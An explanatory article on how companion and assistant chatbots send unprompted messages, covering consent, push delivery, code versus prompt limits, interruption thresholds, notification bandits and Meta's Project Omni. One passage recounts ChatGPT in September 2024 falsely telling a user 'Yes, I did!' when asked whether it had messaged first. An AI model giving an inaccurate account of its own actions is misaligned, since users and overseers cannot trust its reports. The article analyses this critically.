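# Unprompted Messages and Notifications from Companion and Assistant Chatbots

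## What counts as an unprompted message and how it reaches the user

Chatbots mostly reply to what users write, but some also send messages when nobody has written to them. A companion chatbot, offered as a friend, partner or character and used for the relationship itself, may send a "thinking of you" note to someone who has not opened the app for several days. An assistant chatbot, offered as help with tasks and information, may deliver a briefing at breakfast time with the day's appointments and the emails that need an answer.

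These two messages have little in common except their timing. Both are *outreach*, which here means any message a chatbot or its app sends when the user has not just written to it, whatever the channel. A language model need not have written the text, so a stock reminder that the developers wrote once for all users counts too. Ordinary replies do not count, and neither do remarks some chatbots make during a chat to keep it going, such as a guilt-inducing one when the user says goodbye.

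Late replies don't count as unprompted messages either, because the user asked for the answer and is waiting for it, even if it takes twenty minutes. ChatGPT can notify a user when it finishes a slow job such as research or image generation, and Dave's Computer Tips' *How to Stop ChatGPT Notifications* lists a separate setting for these notices.

### Three questions that sort any message

Classifying a chatbot's message requires knowing whether the user asked for it, why the chatbot sent it, and through which channel.

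The most definite way to ask for later messages is a standing request, an instruction the user gives once to authorise them. In an example in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user types "Let me know when my package is delivered", and the assistant sets up an hourly check of the user's Gmail for news of the delivery. Other tasks run at a set time or respond to an event, such as a new message in the workplace chat service Slack. Tasks on eligible paid plans can run as often as once an hour, so a single request can authorise many messages.

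Turning on a setting is a vaguer kind of standing request, because the user agrees to receive messages but leaves most of their content to the system. The companion app Nomi has a setting called "proactive Nomi messages". When it is on, the companion may "carry out an activity" while the user is away and then write about what it did, according to *Nomi.AI*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Kindroid, another companion app, advertises that its characters can message or call first, and lets the user decide when and how often. Google's assistant, Gemini, offers a daily briefing, a set of updates prepared without a new prompt and delivered once a day. Users have to switch on this Daily Brief in the settings, according to Droid Life's *Google Makes Gemini's Daily Brief a Free Feature* (2026). Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*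 says that Gemini then picks out urgent items from the user's inbox and calendar in the background.

Consent is weaker still when the company turns the feature on by default and the user leaves it on. Iris' *Proactive Messages*, the documentation for a small assistant product, describes such a default. The model determines whether to send a message, and the user can adjust or disable the feature.

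Finally, some messages arrive without the user asking for them. OpenAI's help page on tasks explains why some people receive a "Weekly finances update" they never created. Connecting a bank or other financial account to ChatGPT may create the task automatically, and OpenAI may also add it for people who connected an account earlier. The task appears in the same list as those the user created, and it stays on unless the user pauses or deletes it there.

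The reason for a message is separate from the request. A message has a task reason when it helps with something the user is doing, and a relational reason when it maintains the relationship. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) draws this contrast from the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants that share much of their machinery. The assistants' messages had to be useful. One assistant, GAIA, acts unasked only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, not on plans the user happened to mention. The companions could contact the user without a task. One companion, Miru, sends a light greeting after a long silence or after an earlier message went unanswered.

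Feng and colleagues argue that the reason for a message affects how a user can judge the interruption. A user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" note isn't meant to help, so turning it down may feel more like rebuffing someone than switching off a feature. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the systems' design, and the researchers did not run the systems or measure how recipients reacted. They also left out commercial products whose code they could not inspect.

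A product's label does not determine why it sends a message. The same researchers interviewed ten people who had built companions on general-purpose models, and nine described the result as a romantic partner. A companion can also remind its user of a dentist's appointment. It is therefore safer to classify each message than each app. A few messages fit neither reason well, such as the notices about new features that ChatGPT files under "Recommendations", which mostly promote the product.

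The push notification is the most intrusive of the common channels. It is a short message that an app's server sends to the phone through Apple's or Google's delivery service. A message can also wait in the chat until the user next opens it. Google's experimental assistant CC emails a "Your Day Ahead" briefing every morning, according to the company's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025). folk's assistant sends alerts and briefings by text message, according to the company's *What is proactive AI?*. ChatGPT Pulse, a morning briefing, appeared as cards in a feed. OpenAI announces its retirement in *ChatGPT Pulse*.

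An unprompted message often reaches the user through two channels. Android Central's *I finally found a Gemini feature I love* describes how Gemini's Daily Brief arrives as a morning notification, and tapping it opens a Gemini chat that contains the briefing. Counting notifications and chat messages separately would count that briefing twice.

The table applies the three questions to five messages.

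| Message | Did the user ask? | Reason | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reports that a package has arrived | Yes, in the user's own words | Task | Push notification or email |
| CC sends "Your Day Ahead" | Yes, by signing up | Task | Email |
| A Nomi companion describes what it did while the user was away | Yes, by turning on a setting | Relational | Message in the app |
| Iris checks in | Only by leaving a default on | Task or relational, depending on the text | Separate chat thread, plus the messaging app Telegram if the user has connected it |
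| ChatGPT sends a finances update to someone who connected an account before the task existed | No | Task | Push notification or email |

The answers vary independently. The user asked for the Nomi message even though it has no practical use, while the finances update may be quite useful to a person who never requested it. Judging whether outreach is welcome or manipulative therefore requires at least the first two columns, since a rule based only on consent would sort these cases differently from one based only on usefulness.

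### How a push notification travels

A companion app sends an unprompted message, such as a "thinking of you" note, to a phone through a system run by Apple or Google. The two systems follow much the same steps.

1. The groundwork happens when the user first opens the app. The app registers with the push service and receives a token, a code that identifies this copy of the app on this phone. It passes the token to the company's server, which stores it.
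2. Days later, the company's server settles on sending the note. Apple's *Setting up a remote notification server* leaves this choice entirely to the company, which decides what to send and when. A later section takes up how such systems decide.
3. The server puts the text and the token into a request and sends it to Apple Push Notification service or to Google's equivalent, Firebase Cloud Messaging.
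4. The service looks up the phone that belongs to the token and forwards the message. If the phone is offline, the service can hold the message until it reconnects.
5. The phone's operating system receives the message and shows it on the screen, or hands it to the app to deal with. If the user taps the notification, the app opens.

Apple and Google deliver notifications but don't choose them, and companies can rarely avoid using their services. Google's service can also address iPhones, but Google's *FCM Architectural Overview* shows that it hands those messages to Apple for delivery. Specialist firms such as OneSignal and Airship sell their own notification tools, but *The Medium is the Message* (Samarin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) points out that they also depend on Google to reach ordinary Android phones. Android phones sold in China instead use a service from the manufacturer, such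 as Huawei's.

### Silent pushes and notifications made on the phone

Samarin and colleagues distinguish a push, which is a message from the company's server to the app, from a notification, which is what the user sees. People conflate the two in everyday speech, but either can occur without the other.

A silent push is a push without a notification. On an iPhone, it shows no alert or badge and plays no sound. It wakes the app in the background and gives it up to 30 seconds to fetch new content, according to Apple's *Pushing background updates to your App*. Apple gives these pushes low priority, does not guarantee their delivery and advises developers to send no more than two or three an hour. A silent push is not itself outreach, since the user receives nothing to read, but the app may use those seconds to download a message that the user later finds in the chat.

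A notification without a push comes from the app itself. The app writes the text in advance and sets a condition for showing it, which Apple's *User Notifications* describes as a time or a place. For example, an app could schedule a "we miss you" note for three days ahead and restart the three-day wait each time the user opens the app. The note would appear after three days without use, even if no server had sent anything that day. It would look like any other notification on the screen.

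### What the user permits

Both companies require an app to get the user's permission before it shows notifications, with some exceptions. An iPhone asks the user once, the first time the app requests permission, and saves the answer. An iPhone app can also send trial notifications without the user's agreement, which Apple's *Asking permission to use notifications* calls provisional authorization. These make no sound, stay off the lock screen and appear only in the notification centre, each with buttons to keep them or turn them off.

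On phones with Android 13 or later, notifications from a newly installed app stay off until the user allows them. Google's *Notification runtime permission* advises developers to let people get to know the app before asking, for instance by waiting until the third or fourth launch. Apps already installed when the phone was upgraded to Android 13 can generally keep sending notifications without asking, unless the user had turned them off. Users can withdraw permission at any time.

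Permission to notify is much weaker than a request for a particular message. The iPhone prompt covers forms of interruption (alerts, sounds and badges) and does not distinguish a delivery alert from a lonely-sounding greeting. A person who taps "Allow" to learn when a long research job has finished may also have permitted such greetings. Refusing stops notifications on the phone, but the company can still leave a message in the chat or send an email, which is why ChatGPT has separate switches for push and email.

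### Which steps an outsider can see

Anyone with a phone can observe the last step: the text on the screen, the time it arrived and what opens after a tap. With more effort, a researcher can also see what the phone received just before the text appeared. Samarin and colleagues did this in early 2023 with 21 messaging apps that advertised their privacy. They modified the Android software on a test phone to log each push it received from Google, then sent messages from a second phone to trigger the pushes. Four of the apps exposed message content to Google in readable form.

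The same technique should work on a chatbot app, but some apps encrypt the push or leave it empty and fetch the text afterwards. The messenger Signal, for example, sent empty pushes. For an app built like that, the log shows when a push arrived, but the text has to be captured from the screen.

The researchers could not observe the traffic between the company's server and Google, so they could only infer it from what came out at the other end. The decision to send is made even earlier, on the company's own machines. An outsider who records a greeting after three days of silence cannot tell from it whether a timer triggered it, whether a model chose to send it, or how many other drafts the system held back. Open-source projects are easier to study because anyone can read the code that makes the decision, as Feng and colleagues did. The absence of a notification is also weak evidence that none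 was sent, because neither Apple nor Google guarantees delivery, and Apple may merge several notifications from one app if it cannot deliver them immediately.

### ChatGPT's apparent first messages in September 2024

An incident from September 2024 shows how much a message's appearance can differ from the mechanism that produced it. A Reddit user called SentuBill opened ChatGPT and found a new conversation that began with the chatbot asking, "How was your first week at high school? Did you settle in well?" When asked whether it had written first, ChatGPT said that it had. TechRadar's *OpenAI says ChatGPT messaging first was a bug, not a new feature* recounts that other people reported similar openings, including one about health symptoms they had mentioned before, while sceptics pointed out that such a chat could be faked. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change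 AI chatbots forever* (2024) at first suspected that OpenAI was testing a feature on selected users.

OpenAI then told Laptop Mag that it had fixed a fault. The model had been trying to respond to "a message that didn't send properly and appeared blank", and had either produced something generic or drawn on ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. On this account, the question about high school was a reply to an empty message, not a check-in triggered by a timer or designed by OpenAI. The explanation fits the reports, though it rests on OpenAI's word, since only the company could see what its servers had received. If it is correct, ChatGPT's own "Yes, I did!" was wrong, and a chatbot's answer about why it wrote is poor evidence of what triggered the message.

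## How a system decides whether to write first

Before a chatbot sends an unprompted greeting or briefing, its software has to decide whether to send anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that offer help unasked, defines proactivity as judging when to take the initiative, as opposed to acting more often. A system that works well should therefore often decide to send nothing.

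The decision starts with a trigger, the event that makes the system consider sending, such as a timer, a calendar date or a period of silence. A gate then allows or blocks the message. If the gate allows it, a language model or a template supplies the text, the system delivers it, and the user replies, refuses or does nothing. In simplified form, with the designer's choice noted beside each step:

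```
WHEN a trigger occurs                    # a task, the clock or the user's silence?
    IF the code blocks contact now       # which limits does the code enforce?
        stop, or try again later
    draft = model(instructions, memory)  # what may the model draw on?
    IF the result is silence             # is sending or silence the default?
        stop
    deliver(draft)                       # through which channel, at what hour?
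    record reply, refusal or no answer   # does it limit the next attempt?
```

Some systems run their checks after the model has drafted a message, and in others the only check is a sentence in the model's prompt.

### Twelve projects with readable code

The most detailed public evidence on how systems decide whether to write first comes from the open-source projects whose code Feng and colleagues read. They found companions mainly through social media and assistants mainly through eight searches on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026. Ninety-three projects qualified, and two researchers chose twelve of them, mostly for the contrasts between them.

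The main comparison is between four companions (Psycheros, Miru, N.E.K.O and pulse) and four assistants (Leon, Sentient, OpenClaw and GAIA). Letta Code serves as both. The other three projects are components that developers add to an existing system. dylan-heartbeat wakes a companion at intervals, while Ombre-Brain and mcp-memory-service store memories.

For each project, the researchers recorded how it handles memory, identity, unprompted contact, background activity and actions outside the conversation, such as editing files. They linked each observation to specific source lines and noted whether the behaviour was enforced in code or only requested in a prompt. OpenAI's coding agent Codex drafted the records for three projects in a pilot, and two researchers checked those drafts and wrote the rest themselves. They read one version of each project without running it, so a model might behave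 differently in use.

In both companions and assistants, code gives the model an occasion to act, and the model chooses what to do. The companion builders the researchers interviewed tended to think the companion's independence lay in that choice.

### What wakes the model

The simplest trigger is a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the model at intervals even if the user has sent nothing. In pulse, any user activity restarts the timer. When it runs out, the prompt gives the model four options: explore something, create something, contact the user or rest. The dylan-heartbeat component wakes the model once the time since the user's last message passes a threshold. Psycheros can also wake at a scheduled hour, when a file changes or when another program sends it a signal.

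The projects differ more in how they treat the user's silence. The assistants mostly use it as a convenient time to work. Sentient waits until the user is idle, then merges duplicate notes and resolves contradictions between them. OpenClaw offers a recurring job that also waits for idle time, and the code skips it if the checklist is empty.

Miru's prompt tells the model that silence may signal restraint and a long absence may signal coldness, and it encourages light contact that doesn't demand a reply. While the app runs, it also adjusts its stored values for the character's mood and the user's estimated mood as the absence grows. A user who spent a week on a work deadline could therefore receive a greeting based on a guess about their feelings. By contrast, pulse tells the model how long the user has been away mainly so that it doesn't answer a message from days ago as if the conversation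 had just paused.

### What the model writes from

Once triggered, the model draws on stored information about the user, and the projects differ in what they store. GAIA's prompts tell the model to treat the user's own statements, but not the assistant's claims, as evidence about the user, so that a guess is not later treated as fact. Miru stores impressions that the model formed during conversation, including the user's habits and emotional triggers. A message from such a companion about how lonely the user has seemed may rest on an inference the user never confirmed, and its wording would not reveal this.

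Companions and assistants differ only loosely in what they record. The assistant Sentient records facts about health and relationships, while the companion N.E.K.O keeps the user's corrections and, in one of its modes, ignores stretches of conversation in which the user said nothing.

Some companions also keep a record of the times they don't write. When pulse's model chooses to rest, the program saves a short note about the interval and includes it in the prompt for later heartbeats. This lets the companion mention the interval when it next writes, as Nomi's companions do. The dylan-heartbeat component can write diary entries about the times it stayed silent, but the researchers found no code that returns those entries to the model.

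Deleting a memory may not remove it from storage at once. Leon marks a record as deleted and erases it only after a retention period, and both pulse and GAIA keep outdated facts alongside their replacements. Outreach designers therefore have to check that a greeting cannot mention a fact the user asked the system to forget.

### Limits in code and limits in the prompt

A limit in code applies whatever the model writes. In Miru, the model proposes to speak, and the program checks conditions such as the user's recent activity before it delivers anything. In Sentient, a model first judges whether a suggestion is worth sending, given its timing, the user's priorities and earlier suggestions. Code then applies minimum scores and holds notifications during quiet hours. N.E.K.O's code pauses unprompted messages after the user says goodbye and while a reply or a game is under way. Meta's limits on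 follow-up messages, described in the next section, are also limits of this kind.

A limit in the prompt works only if the model follows it. GAIA has some limits in code and others in the prompt. Its code checks the status of a scheduled task before running it, but if a background run starts by mistake, there is only an instruction in the prompt for the model to stop without notifying the user.

In dylan-heartbeat, sending is the default. The model has to output the marker NO_ACTION to stay silent, and the program normally pushes any other text to the phone without review. The alternative is to require a positive decision to send:

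```
dylan-heartbeat:   IF output is not NO_ACTION, send it
Safer default:     IF output is SEND plus a message, send the message
```

The two rules give the same result when the model uses the right format. If it writes "There is nothing to say right now", the first rule sends that sentence to the user and the second sends nothing. Feng and colleagues recommend sending nothing by default, as the second rule does, and storing refusals as fixed rules in the program.

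The same unwelcome message can therefore come from quite different faults. The researchers explain what it would mean in Miru, Sentient, GAIA and dylan-heartbeat, and the same reasoning applies to N.E.K.O and Leon.

| System | What can keep it silent | What an unwanted message suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Miru (companion) | Code checks recent activity before delivery | The developers' checks missed a situation |
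| Sentient (assistant) | Code applies minimum scores and quiet hours | The developers' checks missed a situation |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | Code pauses contact after a goodbye | The pause had ended, or the code did not register the goodbye |
| GAIA (assistant) | The prompt asks the model to stop quietly | The model ignored its instructions |
| Leon (assistant) | Code holds back suggestions like those the user refused | The model misread the refusal, or the waiting period had ended |
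| dylan-heartbeat (companion component) | The model outputs NO_ACTION | Possibly no fault at all, since the system sends by default |

To fix these faults, Miru's developers would add a check, GAIA's would move an instruction from the prompt into code, and dylan-heartbeat's would have to change the system's default behavior.

### How much a prompt alone restrains a model

Feng and colleagues did not measure how often models break such instructions. A related experiment gives some idea, although it concerns questions an assistant asks during a task. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) had eight models handle customer-service requests from simulated users. They scored the burden on the user by counting the models' questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or avoidable, such as asking for a price the model could have looked up.

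With no limit on questions, the burden averaged 29.5 on a 100-point scale. A prompt to ask sparingly reduced the burden to 24.9, and a program that refused any question beyond a cap of one to three reduced it to 13.7. The models' average task score also fell, from 49.4 without a limit to 47.0 with the prompt and 44.7 with the cap.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcement, because the capped models' prompts also included a specific number, while the other models' prompts included only a general request for restraint. The effect also depends on how tight the cap is. In a second test, on research tasks, the caps ranged from one to eight questions, and the average burden was 16.0 with the cap and 15.8 with the prompt. Enforcing a loose limit in code, such as eight messages a day, may therefore have little advantage over asking for restraint in the prompt.

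The researchers also had the model check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers. In customer service, this reduced the burden by a further 13% under the same caps. A similar check on unprompted messages could, for example, stop a companion from asking about a job interview the user has already described.

### After a refusal or no answer

When a user says no, a system may pause, apply a lasting rule, instruct the model, or record the refusal in a file. In N.E.K.O, declining a mini-game lengthens the wait only for the next mini-game invitation. GAIA's prompt instructs the model not to repeat an offer the user has declined.

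In Leon, a refusal has a lasting effect. A model classifies the user's reply, and if it counts as a refusal, the code suggests similar things less often and waits longer between suggestions. This is firmer than GAIA's instruction, but it depends on the model classifying the reply correctly. If the model misclassifies "maybe later," Leon could suppress a reminder the user still wants or keep sending one they don't.

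Miru adds the user's responses to earlier outreach to its records of how the relationship has developed. The researchers found no code that shows these entries to the user. The entries also have no expiry date, so a curt reply in March might still affect how the companion writes in June.

Silence is harder to handle because the user may be annoyed, asleep or content just to have read the message. Miru may greet again after an unanswered message, so ignoring the companion can lead to more contact. A designer who reads silence as a mild refusal would instead lengthen the wait after each unanswered message.

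### Weighing usefulness against interruption

All of these gates are rough ways to decide when an interruption is worth it, a problem researchers studied long before chatbots could write greetings. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed that software should act on its own only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than doing nothing. Expected value is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

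Applied to outreach, the rule is to send a message only if

**p × B > C**

where *p* is the chance that the message is useful, *B* is the benefit if it is, and *C* is the cost of interrupting. Dividing both sides by *B* gives a threshold: the chance of usefulness has to exceed C / B.

This version assumes that the interruption costs the same whether or not the message turns out to be useful. Horvitz's version is more general. He assigned a separate value to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or does not, and the user either wants the action or does not. Acting and waiting are equally good at the probability

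**p\* = L / (L + G)**

where *L* is what the user loses if the program acts when they don't want it to, and *G* is what they gain if it acts when they do. Above p\* the program should act, and below it the program should wait. Putting L = C and G = B − C into this formula returns the simpler threshold, C / B.

Horvitz built the idea into LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. It learned to do this from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was middling, and opened the calendar when it was high. Users could set these thresholds. If they ignored a question, the animated assistant made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

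Deciding whether to write first is harder for a companion than it was for LookOut, whose users were already at the computer reading the email in question. A companion usually has little information about what the person is doing when it writes. Asking first doesn't help much, because a notification reading "Is now a good time?" is itself an interruption.

### A worked example by day and by night

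In this example with invented numbers, an assistant finds an electricity bill due tomorrow. It estimates a 30% chance that a reminder would be useful, because the user may already have arranged the payment. A useful reminder adds 10 points. An interruption subtracts 1 point in the afternoon and 5 points at three in the morning, when it may wake the user.

- **Afternoon:** 0.30 × 10 = 3, which is more than 1, so the assistant sends the reminder. Any chance of usefulness above 10% would be enough.
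- **Night:** 0.30 × 10 = 3, which is less than 5, so the assistant stays silent. The chance would have to exceed 50%.

At night, the best choice is to hold the reminder until morning, when it will be just as useful and disrupt the user far less. Sentient's quiet hours produce that result without any calculation. Suppose, however, that the assistant learns at three in the morning that the user's six o'clock flight is cancelled. If the chance of usefulness is 60% and the benefit is 50 points, the expected benefit is 30 points, well above the 5 points subtracted for the interruption. A quiet-hours rule with no exceptions would hold this warning too.

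The arithmetic is easy, but *p* is hard to estimate. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version of the rule that uses two estimates, the chance that the user needs help and the chance that they would accept it. The system speaks only if the chance of acceptance passes a threshold, which falls as the chance of need rises. If a needless offer is as bad as a missed one, the threshold is about 83% when the chance of need is 20%, and about 53% when it is 90%.

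Their tests used 233 recorded sequences of people coding, writing and going about daily life, and a panel of three language models judged which offers of help were appropriate. More than half of the offers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, were false alarms, compared with 23% of those from the small model that the researchers trained with their method. The gate does not explain the whole difference, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 28% without it. In a separate test with unreliable estimates of need, a fixed threshold of 50% did better than the formula that adjusted to the estimates, so a designer without reliable estimates may be better off with a fixed threshold.

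### Replacing "useful" with "opens the app"

A company cannot easily observe whether a message was useful, but it can record whether the user opened the app. Suppose it keeps the same rule and changes only what counts as success. The next table compares two afternoon messages, again with invented numbers. A success adds 10 points and an interruption subtracts 1.

| Message | Chance it is useful | Score for usefulness | Chance the user opens the app | Score for openings |
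|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your $84 electricity bill is due tomorrow" | 30% | 3 − 1 = **2** | 5% | 0.5 − 1 = **−0.5** |
| "I keep thinking about what you told me" | 5% | 0.5 − 1 = **−0.5** | 25% | 2.5 − 1 = **1.5** |

A system that scores messages by usefulness sends a bill reminder and drops a greeting. If it scores them by how often users open them, it sends the greeting instead, because the greeting leaves something out and so gives the user a reason to tap, while the reminder can be read in full on the lock screen.

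The company can replace the penalty for sending a message in the same way. If it counts only the risk that the user turns notifications off, and ignores lost sleep, the penalty at three in the morning might be 2 points instead of 5. The greeting would then score 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the system would send it.

I chose the numbers to produce this reversal, and a greeting will not always lose on usefulness.

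A greeting from a companion chatbot may do good for someone who values company. If the chance of that were 40%, the greeting would score 3 points for usefulness and rank above the reminder. However, the company's count of app openings doesn't distinguish users who open the app out of worry or guilt from those who were glad to hear from the companion.

### How an algorithm learns which notification to send

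Large apps let an algorithm learn from what users do after each notification instead of filling in such tables by hand. The language-learning app Duolingo published an early and clear example. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes how the app's algorithm chose which prewritten practice reminder each learner received.

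A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from the same options and gradually learns which ones work best. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler would try many machines at first, then put more tokens into those that paid out. Duolingo's algorithm chose among reminders in the same way, and a reminder succeeded if the learner completed a lesson. The notification data that Duolingo later released record whether the learner did so within two hours.

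The method is complicated by reminders that suit only certain people or days, such as a message about a learner's streak (the number of days in a row they have practised). In bandit terminology, an unavailable option is "sleeping". Learners with long streaks also tend to practise no matter which reminder they receive, so any message meant for them looks more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 62% of them practise after a streak reminder and 61% after any other, while a general reminder raises practice among newer learners from 20% to 24%. The streak reminder is followed by a higher rate of practice, but the general one increases practice more. Duolingo therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

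The other complication is that messages become less effective with repetition. In Duolingo's data, new reminders worked better than familiar ones, but an ordinary bandit finds the best option and keeps using it. The engineers therefore lowered the score of any reminder the learner had seen recently and let the score recover over time, following the same forgetting curve that the company uses for vocabulary.

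In an invented example, reminder A has a score of 5 and reminder B a score of 3. Sending A lowers its score by 4 points, a penalty that halves every ten days. The next day, A's score is about 1.3, so the algorithm picks B. After ten days both score 3, and after twenty days A is ahead again with 4. The penalty varies which reminder is sent but does not reduce the number of notifications.

Duolingo analysed about 200 million reminders from roughly five weeks before it built the bandit. In the live experiment, the bandit raised daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%, compared with what the paper calls a strong baseline. These are small percentages of a very large number of people. A completed lesson is closer to what the learner wants than an opened app, since people install Duolingo to practise. Neither increase shows whether learners welcomed the reminders.

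### When a quick signal misleads the algorithm

A bandit needs prompt feedback, but the outcome that matters may take weeks to appear. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a push notification system at a large online marketplace. The system used a same-day signal as its reward because the conversions the business cared about took up to 30 days to register.

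The quick signal was a poor substitute for later conversion when comparing the five messages. Messages that scored higher on it tended to convert worse, with a correlation of about −0.8, even though users who produced the signal were more likely to convert. Both patterns can hold at once because keen users may do well on both measures whatever they receive, while a particular message may attract attention without leading to conversions.

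Five messages are too few for a firm estimate, and the researchers treat the result as a warning sign. They found the same reversal in a later test, which also had little statistical power. A companion app could run an equivalent check by comparing the greetings that get the most taps with the ones users are glad, some weeks later, to have received.

### Learning when to send as well

Duolingo's bandit chose the content of a daily reminder. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes STEPS, a newer system that also learns whether and when to send a notification. ByteDance runs STEPS on Douyin, its Chinese short-video app with more than a billion users.

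Earlier systems either planned each user's notifications a day ahead or checked at fixed intervals whether to send one. STEPS instead uses one model to choose when to check next and a second to decide, at that time, whether to send anything. A less compute-intensive filter discards unpromising occasions before the second model runs. Events such as a livestream by someone the user follows can also start the process. Like Miru and Sentient, STEPS constrains its learned parts with fixed limits in code. It sends nothing for some minutes after a notification or after the user has been active.

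What the system learns to maximise has the same shape as Horvitz's rule:

**reward = user becomes active − λ × user turns notifications off**

The number λ sets how heavily the loss of permission counts, and the company can adjust it without retraining the models. But the formula now counts activity on the app as the benefit and a withdrawn permission as the harm. It doesn't count the irritation of a user who leaves notifications on, perhaps because some of them are useful.

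In a 14-day randomised experiment, STEPS raised the number of days on which users were active by 0.28% compared with the previous system, and 1.9% fewer users turned notifications off. It also reduced the share of users who received more than 30 notifications in a day by 9.3%, although some evidently still did. So even a measure as crude as lost permissions can reduce extreme numbers of notifications.

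The choice of reward affects when STEPS sends notifications. Among people who usually use Douyin heavily but had not opened it that day, STEPS became more likely to send one as the day went on, and was most likely to do so in the evening, when little time was left for them to become active before the day ended. A rule that penalised disturbing the user's rest would make the system less likely to send notifications at that hour.

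## What companion apps send and how users take it

Douyin counts a notification as successful when the user becomes active on the app. Meta had a similar aim in 2025, when it tested unprompted messages from its AI characters, which are chatbots with a name and a personality. Users make most of these characters in AI Studio, a tool that requires no technical skill. They chat with them on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. When Meta (2024) launched AI Studio in the United States, its example characters included a guide to eating like a local and a dog that gives positive affirmations.

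In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents about training chatbot characters to message users first. The documents revealed parts of the purpose, instructions and limits of this outreach, which companies rarely publish.

### Project Omni

The documents came from Alignerr, a data-labelling firm that supplies people to write and rate training examples for AI models. The firm called the work Project Omni internally. According to the project's guidelines, quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the messages would benefit users and eventually improve "re-engagement and user retention". Re-engagement means that people who have stopped writing come back, and retention means that they keep using the product.

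In public, a Meta spokesperson gave another reason, saying the messages would let people "continue exploring topics of interest" and have more meaningful conversations, according to *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana. Both reasons may be sincere, but Meta can count returning users more easily than meaningful conversations.

The sample message in the guidelines comes from "The Maestro of Movie Magic", a character devoted to films. The character begins with "I hope you're having a harmonious day!", asks whether the user has found any new soundtracks or composers, and offers recommendations for "your next movie night". The message doesn't express sadness or need, so a user can ignore it without much discomfort. The offer isn't connected to anything the user was doing at the time, so the reason for the message is mainly relational,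 with a possible task attached.

Freelancers at Alignerr simulated conversations with the characters in SRT, an internal Meta review tool, then rated the follow-ups and refined their wording. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta trains AI bots that initiate conversations themselves* (2025), a follow-up had to fit the character's personality and keep a positive tone, and the best ones mentioned concrete details from earlier chats. The sample is weak by that standard because it could go to anyone who likes film music.

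The reviewers also had to keep the characters away from controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them first, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. This exception is wide. If someone told a character about a divorce, a message about it several days later would comply with the rule, even if it arrived during a work meeting. A stricter rule would let characters discuss a painful subject when the user brings it up, but not send unprompted messages about it.

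When TechCrunch asked how Meta would keep users safe, a Meta spokesperson pointed to disclaimers. One warns that a character's answers may be inaccurate, and another that the characters are not licensed professionals. These warnings help people decide whether to trust an answer, but not whether a character should contact someone who has stopped chatting.

Engadget connects the project to Meta's forecasts of $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue from generative AI in 2025 and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035. BusinessGhana adds that much, perhaps most, of this money would come from companies that host Meta's Llama models. The link to the project is therefore loose, because those payments hardly depend on whether users reply to a chatbot's messages.

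### Meta's limits, applied to one user

Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch, so TechCrunch's article, republished by BusinessGhana, is the most direct public statement of the limits. A character may send a follow-up only within 14 days after the user starts a conversation, and only if the user has sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user doesn't respond to the first follow-up, the character sends no more.

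Other outlets changed the rule when they reported it. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* gives the minimum as five questions, which would exclude someone who chats at length without asking anything. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) requires five messages within the last 14 days, a window that moves forward each day. TechCentral.ie counts the 14 days from the user's first interaction.

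The example of an invented user, Maya, shows where these versions differ. She opens a chat with a film character on 1 June and sends three messages, then sends two more on 4 June and another five on 21 June. The character has never written first. The table shows whether it may do so on each date, and applies the five-message minimum throughout, although TechCentral.ie does not mention it.

| Date | 14 days from the start of a conversation (BusinessGhana) | 14 days from the first interaction (TechCentral.ie) | Five messages in the last 14 days (SiliconANGLE) |
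|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June, after three messages | No | No | No |
| 4 June, after two more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 June, after 12 days of silence | No | No | No |
| 21 June, after five more | Yes, if her return starts a new conversation | No | Yes |

The versions differ only on users who come back. In TechCentral.ie's version, a given character permanently stops sending unprompted messages after two weeks, while in SiliconANGLE's, regular users can receive them for as long as they keep chatting. TechCrunch's wording could fit either version, because it doesn't define a new conversation, and in a messaging app the old thread continues when a user returns.

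If the character instead writes on 8 June and Maya ignores the message, the character must then stay silent, whereas the open-source companion Miru may greet again. None of these outlets explains whether Maya's return on 21 June would make her eligible again. It is also unclear what counts as a response. On a literal reading, the character could follow up again even if Maya replied "Please stop writing to me."

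A curious user can reach the five-message minimum in a couple of minutes. The minimum applies to each character separately, and the published limits include no total across characters. A person who sends five messages to each of six characters could therefore receive six follow-ups within two weeks, even if they ignore every one. Researchers can check such cases with their own accounts, as a later section explains.

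### From a test to a feature on Instagram

In early July 2025, it was unclear whether ordinary users were receiving these messages. The Decoder reports that Meta declined to tell Business Insider which features were public, and that some were apparently in early testing and others in internal trials.

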